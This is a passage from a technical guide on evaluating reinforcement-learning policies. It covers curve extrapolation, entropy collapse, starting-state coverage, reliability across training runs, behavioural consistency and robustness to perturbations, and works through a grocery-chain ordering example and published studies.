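That conclusion depends on the estimate of A, which early data may not determine. A second curve, with A = 0.70, B = 0.71 and C_mid = 3,550, stays within about 0.6 percentage points of the first from 1,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours and reaches 0.66 at 100,000. It would be hard to tell the two apart using scores up to 8,000 GPU-hours, yet one implies stopping soon and the other implies much more training. The owner should therefore report the range of final levels that fit the data about equally well, and check the prediction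 against the next stretch of the run before relying on it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also fitted such curves and checked how well they predicted performance later in training. The reliability of the predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test, so a forecast that works for one subject may fail for another. Khatri and colleagues' two long runs went only two to three times as far as the data used for the fit, so they don't support forecasting a long run from its first tenth.

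### What a falling entropy indicates

A language model's curve can also flatten because the model has stopped trying different things. Engineers watch for this with the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

```
H(s) = − Σ_a π(a | s) · ln π(a | s)
```

The entropy is 0.69 when two options are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has a probability of 99%. In a language model, the options are the possible next tokens, and engineers average the entropy over many positions in the text.

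Some fall in the variety of a model's answers is normal, since a model that has learned the right answer should choose it more often. But losing variety can also nearly stop progress on hard problems. In the common method that Khatri and colleagues start from, the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the trainer compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 5% chance of success per answer, this happens 44% of the time. If the model drops a rare approach that sometimes worked and the chance falls to 1%, it happens 85% of the time. A model that still varied its answers could have gone on learning. Khatri and colleagues use a modified limit on the size of updates, which many teams have adopted to keep variety from collapsing.

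Cheng and colleagues looked for this narrowing in the solutions themselves. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to sort the answers by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been rare before training rather than new, because 16 answers is a small sample.

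The narrowing can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a second in 1%. Its average success on a single attempt is 25.5%, and with 1,024 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first figure to 90% and cuts the second to zero, single-attempt success rises to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it makes. Cheng and colleagues found this combination of a higher score on one attempt and a lower score on 1,024 more often than any other, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training one of the models on mathematics raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

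Falling entropy is therefore a reason to measure success over many attempts before deciding that training has finished. If that score is falling too, the model no longer finds some solutions it used to find, and an earlier checkpoint may be better for a product that generates many answers and checks them automatically. If the product gives each user one answer, the owner can accept the loss and use single-attempt success to judge whether training has levelled off.

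## Testing consistency across starting states and training runs

The checkpoint with the best average performance may still fail every time in a few stores. It also comes from a single training run, and the grocery chain plans to retrain every quarter. The chain therefore has to check whether this policy performs well from every starting state and whether new training runs produce policies that are as good.

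### Building the set of starting states

A policy's own episodes visit only the situations that its own actions lead to. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how the policy could come to be in them:

- On-policy states are those the policy visits when it acts as it has learned to, such as a store with a normal amount of stock.
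- Off-policy states are those that only other actions would lead to. The chain's policy could fill a stockroom with three months of tinned soup, but it never does.
- Unreachable states are valid situations that no sequence of actions produces from the training starts. If the simulator limits orders so that no store ever holds more than 600 cases of soup, a store that takes in 2,000 cases from a closing branch is in an unreachable state.

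Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) point out in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that no sequence of actions leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one, because any state that follows from a reachable state is itself reachable. More exploration during training can therefore cover off-policy states but not unreachable ones, which the designer has to add to the starting states or build into the simulator. These states are unreachable only in training and can still occur once the policy is deployed.

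Most of the chain's test starts should be ordinary ones drawn at random from store records. Field records also supply rare starts, such as the morning after a flood or a freezer failure.

The evaluator can create more starting states by letting the policy run a store for a few weeks, replacing its orders with random ones for k nights, and then handing control back. A small k gives states close to those the policy normally reaches, while a large k may leave the store in such disorder that no policy could achieve a good result for the quarter.

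Starting states can also come from other competent policies, including human managers, policies from other training runs, and the incumbent. The incumbent's states matter most to the chain, because the new policy will start from them in every store on its first morning.

Some starting states lead to poor results under any policy, so the evaluator also runs a reference policy from each starting state. Without that comparison, a poor result could mean either that the policy is weak or that the store started in a state where no policy could do well.

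The chain should report the rare starts separately or weight them by how often they occur. Suppose the test has 800 ordinary starts with an average gain of £100 a day over the incumbent, and 100 flood starts with an average loss of £900 a day. The unweighted average is a loss of about £11 a day. If floods affect 1% of store-quarters, the correctly weighted average is a gain of £90 a day.

### What an average hides

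Suppose the test covers 20 equally common groups of starting states. The policy succeeds every time in 19 of them and never in the last. Its average success rate is 95%, the same as that of a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from every start. Three other summaries describe the lower end of the results:

- The worst-group score is the lowest group average. It is 0% for the first policy and 95% for the second.
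- The lower-tail mean, which the chain already uses for poor quarters, is E[G | G ≤ q], where G is the return and q is the value that 5% of returns do not exceed. It is 0% for both policies, since each fails in 5% of episodes.
- The share of starts below a floor is the proportion of starting states from which the policy's expected result is too low. With a floor of 90% success, it is 5% for the first policy and zero for the second.

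The lower-tail mean doesn't distinguish between these two policies because it averages the worst returns whether they come from bad luck or bad starting states. It is therefore the right summary for an owner who has to survive the losses whatever their cause, but a poor guide to what needs fixing.

The worst-group score depends on how the chain defines the groups. If it groups stores only by region, a failure that affects small stores in December won't show up in any region's average. Small groups also make the score noisy. With 45 store-quarters per group, the lowest-scoring of 20 equally good groups will look about £110 worse than it is, just as the best of 20 checkpoints looks too good.

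The chain can allow for this by requiring the lower 95% limit of every group to exceed a low floor, such as −£200. A policy with a true average gain of £80 in every group would pass all 20 tests about 98% of the time, while one whose true average gain is at or below the floor in at least one group would pass at most 5% of the time.

### Separating the effect of the start from chance

The variance of the policy's gain G over the incumbent splits exactly into two parts:

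```
Var(G) = variance, over starts s, of the average gain from s
       + average, over starts s, of the variance of the gain from s
```

In the earlier calculations, the chain's gain in a single store-quarter had a standard deviation of £400, so its variance is 160,000. Suppose the average gain varies between starting states with a standard deviation of £240, and the gain from any one starting state varies with a standard deviation of £320. The corresponding variances are 57,600 and 102,400, so the starting state accounts for 36% of the total variance and chance within the quarter accounts for the other 64%.

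Simulating one quarter from each starting state cannot separate the variance due to the starting state from the variance due to chance. The evaluator could instead simulate ten quarters from each of 90 starting states, with different customers every time. The spread among the ten quarters from the same start gives the chance variance directly. The variance of the 90 averages would be 57,600 + 102,400/10 = 67,840, because each average still contains a tenth of the chance variance. Subtracting that tenth leaves 57,600, the variance due to the starting state.

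The split changes what the chain should do. If the average gain is £80 and the gains from different starts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £240, the policy does worse than the incumbent from about 37% of starting states. The chain could leave the incumbent in charge of those stores or train more on such starts. If the whole £400 standard deviation came from chance, the policy would be better than the incumbent from every start. Single store-quarters would show a loss 42% of the time in both cases. Averaging ten quarters per start helps, but in the second case the averages would still show a loss from 26% of starts, when the true share is zero. The chain should therefore not treat the share of starts with a negative average as the share where the policy is worse.

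This test should be separate from the one for the average gain, because repeating starts makes the average less precise. The standard error of the average is £13 with 900 different starts and £27 with 90 starts repeated ten times, although both use the same number of store-quarters.

### How trained policies have handled unfamiliar starts

Witty and colleagues tested policies on Amidar, an Atari game in which a player fills in the lines of a board while avoiding five enemies. They trained with a standard algorithm for about 50 million actions, until the reward levelled off. The game always begins in the same state, so they built a version in which they could change the starting state. When they filled in one line in advance, which brought the player closer to finishing the level, the policy's reward fell by a factor of about ten. The policy mostly stood still after several such changes, or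 when the player started elsewhere on the board.

To see what reward was achievable, the researchers also trained policies directly on each changed starting state. These policies earned 90% of the normal reward from random positions and 77% with lines already filled in, so the standard policy's collapse in those conditions was not due to harder games. With some enemies removed, even the policy trained for that condition earned only 14%, so a low score there is hard to interpret.

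Checkpoints from before the plateau did slightly better in the changed games than the final checkpoint. A policy trained with 50 random actions at the start of each episode scored almost twice as much from the changed openings and from positions that human players had reached.

Weltevrede and colleagues found a similar effect in a small maze of four rooms. They trained on 40 starting states and varied only how long the policy kept exploring, with 100 random seeds for each setting. Training return was nearly the same across settings, but the policies that had explored longer did better on 40 unseen starting states, including some in layouts they could never have reached. In both studies, the difference did not show in the training curve.

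Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a larger study, *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, which tested 160 policies for simulated walking robots, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots. One policy controlled the robot for part of an episode, and then another took over. They call a state controllable if it lies on a high-return episode of some policy, with enough steps left to test what follows. To find such states, they recorded 200 episodes of every policy, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and took five states from each. A takeover counted as a failure if the robot fell within a set number of steps.

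The table shows how often policies failed after taking over from others trained with the same algorithm but different seeds. The reference column gives the range of failure rates when the original policies continued from their own states.

| Robot | Reference | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO trained on disturbed observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.1–3.9% | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
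| Walker2d | 0.0–0.8% | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Hopper | 0.0–0.9% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% | 39.5% |
| Ant | 0.6–1.3% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The low reference rates show that the states were recoverable. Each policy held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture, and when another policy took over, the robot often lost its balance while changing posture. The four-legged Ant rarely fell because it is easy to keep upright. Individual policies varied widely. For example, the 38.0% for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

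These rates describe four training methods as of 2023, so they can guide what to test for but don't predict how a newer policy will score. They also overstate the danger for a robot that runs a single policy from startup, since it never has to continue from a posture another policy left it in. The test matters when a policy takes control from another controller, as when a self-driving system takes over from a person or a trained policy takes over running a grocery store.

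Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by changing the states where training episodes began. When SAC was also trained from the states of one other trained policy, its failure rate on Humanoid rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because it adapted too closely to that policy's style. With eight other policies, the rate fell to 11.4%. Another method, which needs less computation, restarts training episodes from the policy's own earlier states, choosing those with low predicted returns. This reduced the rate to 5.8% with the same amount of training and no loss of ordinary return. If an owner trains on such starts, the final test needs states from policies not used in training.

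### A physical test where one evaluation was not enough

The previous examples are simulations, but in *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used a real cart on a rail, which has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it there. They trained a policy five times and ran one 20-second evaluation after each training episode. In the fifth run, the policy saved after 74 episodes had the lowest average cost.

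They then evaluated that policy and four later ones from the same run five more times each. These evaluations started from random positions and lasted up to four minutes. The table shows the means and standard deviations.

| Saved after episode | Steps until the pole stayed up | Average tilt while balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 75.6 ± 11.3 | 1.68° ± 0.07° |
| 105 | 844.8 ± 1,446.2 | 1.48° ± 0.05° |
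| 134 | 71.4 ± 10.3 | 1.24° ± 0.06° |
| 160 | 91.0 ± 27.2 | 1.23° ± 0.05° |
| 206 | 77.8 ± 22.3 | 1.27° ± 0.10° |

Lange and colleagues preferred policy 134, though they claim no certainty. Its 4.2-step advantage over policy 74 in swinging the pole up is too small to be meaningful, given a standard error of about seven, but it is clearly steadier at balancing. The single evaluation did not show this because most of the average cost comes from the swing-up, which depends heavily on where the cart and pole begin. Policy 105 looked fine in its single evaluation but dropped the pole in several of the longer ones.

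The starting states also distorted the learning curve. Each evaluation began wherever the last training episode had left the cart, after the policy update. Updates took longer as data accumulated, so the pole lost more of its swing before each evaluation and the starts became harder. In all five runs, performance seemed to decline slightly between about 120 and 200 episodes, which the researchers attribute to this delay. A few later policies scored very poorly because they started near the end of the rail, but from random positions they did about as well as policies from nearby episodes. Evaluating every policy from the same set of starting states would have prevented both distortions.

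### Measuring reliability between training runs

Consistency between training runs matters to the chain because it will retrain its policy. Users who never retrain a policy need it to be consistent only across starting states.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes seven measures of reliability, which cover variation over time within a run, between runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. For each kind of variation, the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) measures the typical spread, and the lower-tail mean measures the bad cases.

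| Variation | Typical spread | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a run | Range of the changes between successive evaluations, within a moving window | Average of the worst drops from one evaluation to the next; average of the deepest falls below an earlier peak |
| Between training runs | Range of returns at the same point in training, after smoothing | Average final return of the worst runs |
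| Between episodes of one policy | Range of episode returns | Average of the worst episodes |

Calculating instability from the changes between evaluations keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. Measuring how far performance falls below an earlier peak detects slow decline, which comparisons of successive evaluations miss. In tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

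*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) shows why both columns are necessary. It compares reward functions for network defence, with 25 policies trained on each in every setting. The measure is how many machines an attacker controlled during or at the end of each step, whichever was higher. On a simulated network of 50 machines where the defender moved first and could place decoys, a simple reward for keeping every machine secure led to a perfect score in 23 of 25 runs. The average across all 25 was 1.36 compromised machines, so if the 23 perfect runs scored exactly zero, the other two averaged 17. The interquartile range is zero because at least three-quarters of the runs are identical, so only the average of the worst runs shows the failures. That average needs many runs, since the worst 5% of 25 runs is little more than one run.

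When the order of moves was random, among policies trained with the same reward, the best allowed 0.94 compromised machines and the average allowed 27. Publishing only the best run would have been very misleading.

Bates and colleagues' results on MiniCAGE, the simulated company network with 13 machines, support their conclusion that simple, goal-aligned rewards give better policies, but not that those policies are less risky. Policies rewarded for keeping the network secure averaged slightly fewer compromised machines than those trained with the default reward (1.29 against 1.41), but had more in the worst 5% of cases (3.11 against 2.02). Policies penalised only for losing the critical server varied least over time and between runs, but had by far the most compromised machines, averaging 2.77.

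Their measure of variation between runs also differs from that of Chan and colleagues. They subtract the mean from each run's reward and divide by the standard deviation before taking the interquartile range. Judging by the formula, the mean and standard deviation appear to come from the runs being compared. If so, doubling every run's distance from the average would not change the result. The measure would then reflect the shape of the distribution and not its width, so an owner should use the interquartile range in the original units, such as pounds.

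*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined several of Chan and colleagues' measures with others designed for epidemic control. The best-performing algorithms had the same ranks under the combined set as under the original measures alone. The paper presents this as a reason for added confidence, but some agreement was inevitable because the combined ranking includes the original measures.

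Language-model training has the same problem with single runs. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. The original model's F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases, was 0.536. Training with a reward for correct decisions gave 0.520, and adding a reward for relying on its written reasoning gave 0.549. When the researchers repeated the training with other seeds, the scores varied by at least as much as these differences, so a team with one run per reward might have concluded without good evidence that the second reward was better.

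### When training runs produce different behaviour

Ten policies with equal returns may still act differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the behavioural consistency of a training procedure by comparing the policies π_i and π_j from pairs of independent runs:

```
V = average over pairs of runs i, j of
      average over states s of  D( π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s) )
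```

D is any measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and a lower V means more consistent behaviour. The states come from the episodes of all the policies that the procedure produces, so disagreement about situations that none of them visits does not count. The calculation resembles the comparison of neighbouring checkpoints, except that it compares finished policies from separate runs. In their experiments, Hussing and colleagues use a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

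```
KL(p, q) = Σ_a p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )
```

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical. If one policy places a large order with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 nats in either direction.

The method builds on algorithms that reward a policy for keeping its choices varied. Such a policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the estimated return and a higher temperature, α, makes the choices more even. Suppose Q is £10 for a small order and £9 for a large one in one run, and the reverse in another. At α = 0.25, each policy chooses its higher-valued order 98% of the time, and the KL divergence between the policies is 3.86. At α = 2, each chooses its higher-valued order 62% of the time, and the divergence is 0.12. However, at this higher temperature, a run with the correct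 values makes the worse choice 38% of the time.

This suggests raising the temperature α only where runs disagree. Let d be the largest difference between the two runs' action values in a state. The log ratio of their probabilities for an action has two parts. The first is the difference in the action's value divided by α, which is at most d/α. The second comes from the sums that normalize the probabilities. Matching terms in the two sums differ by a factor of at most exp(d/α), so this part is also at most d/α. The KL divergence averages the log ratio over actions, so it is at most 2d/α. Setting α to at least d/κ therefore keeps the divergence at or below 2κ, for any κ the designer chooses.

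Another run's estimates aren't available during a single training run, so the new method, QED, substitutes the disagreement between two critics, which many algorithms already train in parallel. In each state, QED samples several actions from the current policy and averages the critics' disagreements, giving more weight to the larger ones. It divides this average by an adjustable constant and the number of action dimensions to get the temperature. As the disagreement shrinks, the temperature falls and the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest estimated value. The two critics learn from the same data, so they may share errors that an independent run would not make. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions and the same temperature in both runs. Neither assumption holds in the experiments, so the evidence for QED is empirical.

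That evidence comes from 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. QED reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude with both algorithms tested, and it also cut the spread in returns by up to half with the more stable one. The abstract reports no loss of performance, which is true for well-chosen settings. At the setting with the lowest divergence, learning was slower, and the return fell by about 5% with the more stable algorithm and by more than 10% with the other.

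Divergence is lower between more random policies, even if their preferred actions stay far apart, so Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps, which fell too. In a running task, three ordinary policies began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while all three policies trained with QED began with a wide jump.

### Whether different behaviour is a fault

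A policy that always orders ten cases a night is perfectly consistent between runs, with a V of zero. So is the random policy, which earns far less than the incumbent. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge this and say that consistency must accompany another aim, such as a high return. The chain would therefore compare behaviour only among policies that have passed its tests. Even then, all ten policies could share the same fault, such as sending too many small deliveries.

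Differences in behaviour can also be harmless, as when two policies for the warehouse cart always take different smooth routes to the desk. Their KL divergence is still infinite at the square where the routes divide, because each policy gives zero probability to a move that the other always makes. Hussing and colleagues leave open the question of when to preserve such variety. It has some value because an owner with ten different policies can keep the one that performs best on the target objective.

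Differences between training runs can cause problems that the return does not measure for an owner who retrains regularly. If one quarter's policy sends most deliveries on Monday and the next quarter's sends them on Thursday, every store has to rewrite its staff rota, even though profit in the simulator may be identical. These differences also make the reward harder to improve. When engineers change the reward and the new policy places different orders, they can't tell from a single run whether the new reward or the new seed caused the change.

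The chain can avoid penalising harmless differences by comparing the outcomes it cares about, such as deliveries per week or cases arriving on each weekday, and limiting how much these may change between quarters. It should still test every new policy from the full set of starting states, however closely its behaviour matches the last one. Policies that behave alike reach similar states, so starting one where another left off is an easy test. Harder starting states will have to come from the incumbent, from human managers or from policies trained differently.

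## Testing robustness to perturbation

A policy can come to depend on its simulator's rules, which usually stay fixed, but real suppliers, sensors and customers behave less consistently. The grocery chain's criteria therefore require the new policy to beat the incumbent under a written list of changes, called the perturbation set. The policy does not train further during these tests.

### Where changes enter

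*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of training methods with a shared set of tests, sorts changes by where they enter the exchange between policy and environment. The table adapts this scheme to the grocery chain and to a language-model agent, a language model that uses tools such as a search engine.

| Where the change enters | Grocery chain | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
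| Observations | A day's sales data is missing | A user words the same request differently |
| Actions | The depot sends nine cases when the policy ordered ten | A tool rejects a valid command |
| Environment dynamics | Milk spoils faster after a refrigeration fault | A website changes its layout |
| Delays | Deliveries arrive two days late | A search tool returns last week's results |
| Outside demand | Customers buy 20% more | Users send longer and harder requests |

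Strictly speaking, demand is part of the environment's dynamics, but it has its own row because the chain records it separately. Chen and colleagues also include changes to the reward signal and to the meaning of a scene, such as a moved goal.

Similar events can belong in different rows. A late delivery and a late stock record, for example, need separate tests. If a delivery is late and the policy can observe that it hasn't arrived, the policy can plan around the gap. If the delivery is on time but the stock record is updated late, the policy may order the same goods twice.

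Even a low rate of tool failure can affect many tasks. If 2% of tool calls fail and a task takes 40 calls, about 55% of tasks will include at least one failure. A test should include tools that return errors and tools that return plausible but incomplete results, since an agent can retry after an error message but has no obvious reason to retry after a result that looks right.

Delays can look harmless in a simulator that has no randomness. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) explains that a policy with a perfect model of a deterministic environment can work out the state in which its action will take effect and plan as if there were no delay, but it can't do this when events are random. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) gives an example from a simulated running task with delays of zero to ten steps. One method,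 DCAC, scored highly when the delays were the only disturbance, but its performance fell sharply with strong noise added to the actions as well.

### Setting the sizes from field records

Researchers often choose round numbers for the size of a perturbation. On three simulated walking tasks, Chen and colleagues multiply gravity, body shape and motor strength by 0.9 and 1.1 at the mildest of four levels and by 0.6 and 1.4 at the most severe. Evenly spaced levels make it easy to compare methods, but an owner can't use them to determine which level a robot will encounter in use.

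They can also put changes in a strange order. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a point, the same benchmark places a motor setting of 0.1 at the third level and a setting of 2 at the fourth, because the normal value is 1, and 0.1 differs from it by 0.9 while 2 differs by 1.0. Measured as ratios, the tenfold reduction is much larger than the doubling.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes its perturbations in enough detail for others to repeat them. They include action delays of one or two steps, mass multiplied by 1.25 or 0.80, and friction multiplied by 1.50 or 0.70. The grocery chain needs an equally precise list, with perturbation sizes taken from its own records.

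The chain uses the first six years of those records, because the last two belong to the final test set. For 120 stores, that is 2,880 store-quarters. Deliveries averaged at least two days late in 4% of them, and demand was at least 20% above forecast in 9%. The chain decides to test every change that occurred in at least 1% of store-quarters.

The records also show which changes occur together. If late deliveries and high demand were independent, they would coincide in about ten store-quarters (0.04 · 0.09 · 2,880). They coincide in 29, or 1%, perhaps because a busy season strains the suppliers too. The chain's original criteria tested the two changes only separately, so it adds a test of the combination as a dated amendment before anyone sees a result.

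Frequencies estimated this way can be unreliable. A supplier's problem tends to affect many stores at once, so the 29 store-quarters might come from only two bad quarters. If quarters are independent, an event that never occurred in the 24 quarters on record could still have a true rate of up to 12% per quarter, at 95% confidence. For such events, the chain has to add perturbation sizes based on other evidence, such as the longest delay its contracts allow.

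### The lowest return and the average return

Let J(π, p) be the expected return of policy π under perturbation p, let P be the perturbation set, and let f(p) be how often p occurs. The robust value is the lowest expected return over the set:

```
robust value  = minimum over p in P of  J(π, p)
average value = Σ over p in P of  f(p) · J(π, p)
```

The two can rank policies differently. McFadden and colleagues trained policies to defend a simulated company network against one of two attackers or a mixture of both. The direct attacker heads straight for the critical server, while the wandering one tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender's best possible score is zero.

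| Trained against | Tested on direct attacker | Tested on wandering attacker | Tested on both, mixed | Lower of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 | −104.1 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 | −79.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained against the direct attacker beats the one trained against the wandering attacker on the mixed test, but only by about one standard error, which may be chance. It is the worst of the three on robust value, by about two standard errors.

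Whether the average or the minimum is the better summary depends on the owner. An owner who meets many independent situations can offset a bad one against the good ones, so the average is suitable. The minimum is better for an owner who can't survive the bad one, or whose opponent chooses which situation occurs. A network defender, for example, faces an opponent who will use whichever attack works.

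For the grocery chain, the lowest return is less useful than the lowest gain over the incumbent. In the table, each change lasts a whole simulated quarter, and amounts are per store per day.

| Conditions | Share of store-quarters | Incumbent | New policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | £4,000 | £4,100 | £100 |
| Demand 20% lower | 8% | £3,200 | £3,290 | £90 |
| Demand 20% higher | 8% | £4,450 | £4,600 | £150 |
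| Deliveries two days late | 3% | £3,700 | £3,760 | £60 |
| Demand 20% higher and deliveries two days late | 1% | £3,820 | £3,720 | −£100 |

The new policy's lowest reward, £3,290, comes when demand falls, because no policy can earn much with few customers. Its lowest gain comes when deliveries are late and demand is high. The policy saves money by keeping less spare stock, which is enough to cover either problem alone but runs out before the delivery arrives when both occur. Adding the separate effects to the ordinary gain would have predicted a gain of £110 (100 + 50 − 40).

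The average gain, weighted by frequency, is still £100. But if the combination hits all 120 stores in the same quarter, the loss of £9,100 per store adds up to about £1.1 million. The chain can't count on good results elsewhere to offset it that quarter.

An agent's average success rate across reworded instructions doesn't show how consistently it solves each task. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks on average over five wordings of each. It might solve the same 80% under every wording, or its successes might be independent across wordings, in which case it would solve only about 33% of tasks under all five. An agent that samples its answers can also produce different results from the same wording, so the evaluator should run the original wording five times as a control. The evaluator must also check that each rewording describes the same task.

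### Drawing a curve and setting a floor

Testing one size gives a pass or a fail but doesn't show how close the policy is to trouble. The evaluator can instead run the frozen policy at several sizes, with the same simulated customers each time, and plot the result against the size. For late deliveries, with 900 store-quarters at each point and the usual standard deviation of £400, the chain might get:

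| Average delay in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per store per day | £100 | £85 | £60 | £10 | −£70 |
| Lower 95% limit | £78 | £63 | £38 | −£12 | −£92 |

The lower limit has to stay above the floor of £0 over the whole range of average delays set from the records. The policy passes at average delays of up to two days. At three days it may still be better than the incumbent, but the test can't establish that. If average delays of three days occur in only 0.3% of store-quarters, they fall outside the range, though the steep drop after two days is a reason to watch for them.

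A second curve, with demand 20% higher, starts at £150 and falls to £40 at one day and −£100 at two. The range of delays the policy can handle therefore shrinks from two days to one.

The perturbation sizes tested should be close together, because a policy's performance doesn't always fall steadily as the perturbation grows. A one-day delay might move Friday's delivery to Saturday, when nobody is there to unload it, and do more damage than a three-day delay. Testing only the largest size would miss this.

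Curves often show the percentage of normal performance that a policy retains. This measure fails when returns can be zero or negative. McFadden and colleagues also changed who moves first on the simulated network. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The usual formula divides the second score by the first, which gives 423% of performance retained even though the defender did far worse.

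Percentage declines can mislead even when every return is positive. A policy that falls from 100 to 60 loses 40%, and one that falls from 50 to 40 loses 20%, yet the first has the higher return with and without the perturbation. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) measures robustness by the decline in performance, and reports falls of 62.4% and 78.9% for two competing methods. Choosing a policy from these figures also requires knowing the returns.

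Plain units such as pounds avoid both problems. To compare tasks with different units, Chen and colleagues use a score with two fixed reference returns for each task:

```
score = 100 · (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)
```

The references don't change with the policy or the perturbation, so a ten-point drop on a given task always means the same loss of return. A negative score isn't a problem, because nothing is divided by it.

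### What experiments have found

McFadden and colleagues trained policies to find SQL-injection flaws, which let a visitor enter text that a website's database runs as a command. Many sites sanitise the input as a defence, removing or neutralising risky characters. One group of policies trained on sites with and without this defence, and the other only on sites without it. Each result is the average of 20 runs.

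| Training sites | Flaws found without sanitisation | Flaws found with sanitisation |
|---|---|---|
| With and without sanitisation | 88.5% | 41.1% |
| Without sanitisation only | 88.7% | 29.8% |

A test on unsanitised sites could not have distinguished the two groups. Sanitisation lowered the first group's result by 47.4 percentage points even though that group had practised against it, so most of the drop seems to reflect a harder task rather than an unfamiliar one. The remaining 11.3-point difference between the groups, a little more than two standard errors, is a better measure of the effect of the missing practice. The benchmark has only ten test cases, and repeating the training doesn't make them more representative of real websites.

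In *Reliable Policy Iteration*, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) changed the physics of two tasks in which a moving cart balances a pole. They halved or doubled gravity, the cart's mass or the pole's mass, one at a time, and trained with ten random seeds on each of the 12 variants. Their method, RPI, is designed to keep its estimates of future reward below what the policy earns, because overestimates can steer training towards bad actions. On the first task, RPI outperformed the older methods DQN and Double DQN, and matched PPO. On the second, it learned faster than PPO and TD3.

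These results concern the training procedure rather than a finished policy. Each method trained a new policy under the changed physics, using settings tuned on the original task. No policy was trained under normal gravity and then tested under doubled gravity. The grocery chain could use both kinds of test, because its policy has to cope with a change until the next quarterly retraining, and that retraining has to work under the new conditions.

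Chen and colleagues froze their policies and compared six standard training methods with 14 designed for robustness, using five seeds and 20 episodes for each of 220 perturbations. The robust methods scored higher on average at every severity level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups' scores fell. The result supports robust training but does not show that it solves the problem of sensitivity to perturbation.

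They then tested the strongest method that learns by interacting with the environment and the strongest that learns from recorded data under several changes at once. On both tasks, the combined changes lowered scores more than any single change did, to less than half their normal level. On Hopper, the one-legged jumper, delays alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because the jumper falls when a correction comes late.

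A policy can also score well while exceeding a physical limit. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods each succeeded 99.6% of the time under changed conditions. One stayed within its limit for strain on the joints in 84% of episodes, and the other in none.

The same benchmark includes π0.5, a robot policy that builds on a model trained on images and language. Chen and colleagues trained it further to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then applied eight kinds of change. Under the largest changes, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance with altered gravity but only 33% with a blurred camera image. Changing the brightness altered the image seven times as much as the blur did, yet had almost no effect on performance. The size of a change to the input is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms performance. On each of the eight curves, they also marked the size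 of change they had measured on the real robot, which an owner needs to interpret the curve.

### Random tests and searches for the worst case

The chain can test every combination of five delays and nine levels of demand if both stay fixed for the whole quarter. At two seconds per store-quarter, running both policies on 900 store-quarters for each of the 45 combinations takes 45 processor-hours. But if the delay can take any of five values in each of 13 weeks, there are 5^13, or about 1.2 billion, possible sequences of delays.

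The chain could test the policy on a random sample of these sequences. If the policy handles all 299 sequences in a sample, the chain can claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails on fewer than 1% of sequences. The claim holds only for sequences drawn in the same way, and it assumes that the evaluator has simulated each sequence often enough to recognise a failure. With 1.2 billion possible sequences, a policy that passes this test could still fail on nearly 12 million of them.

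The other option is to search for failures. The evaluator starts from an ordinary quarter, tries each of the four other delays in each week, and keeps the change that reduces the gain most. The next round starts from the changed quarter. Each round takes 52 sequences, or about five processor-hours at 90 store-quarters per sequence for both policies. Because the search picks the lowest of many noisy results, the evaluator has to simulate the final sequence again with new customers.

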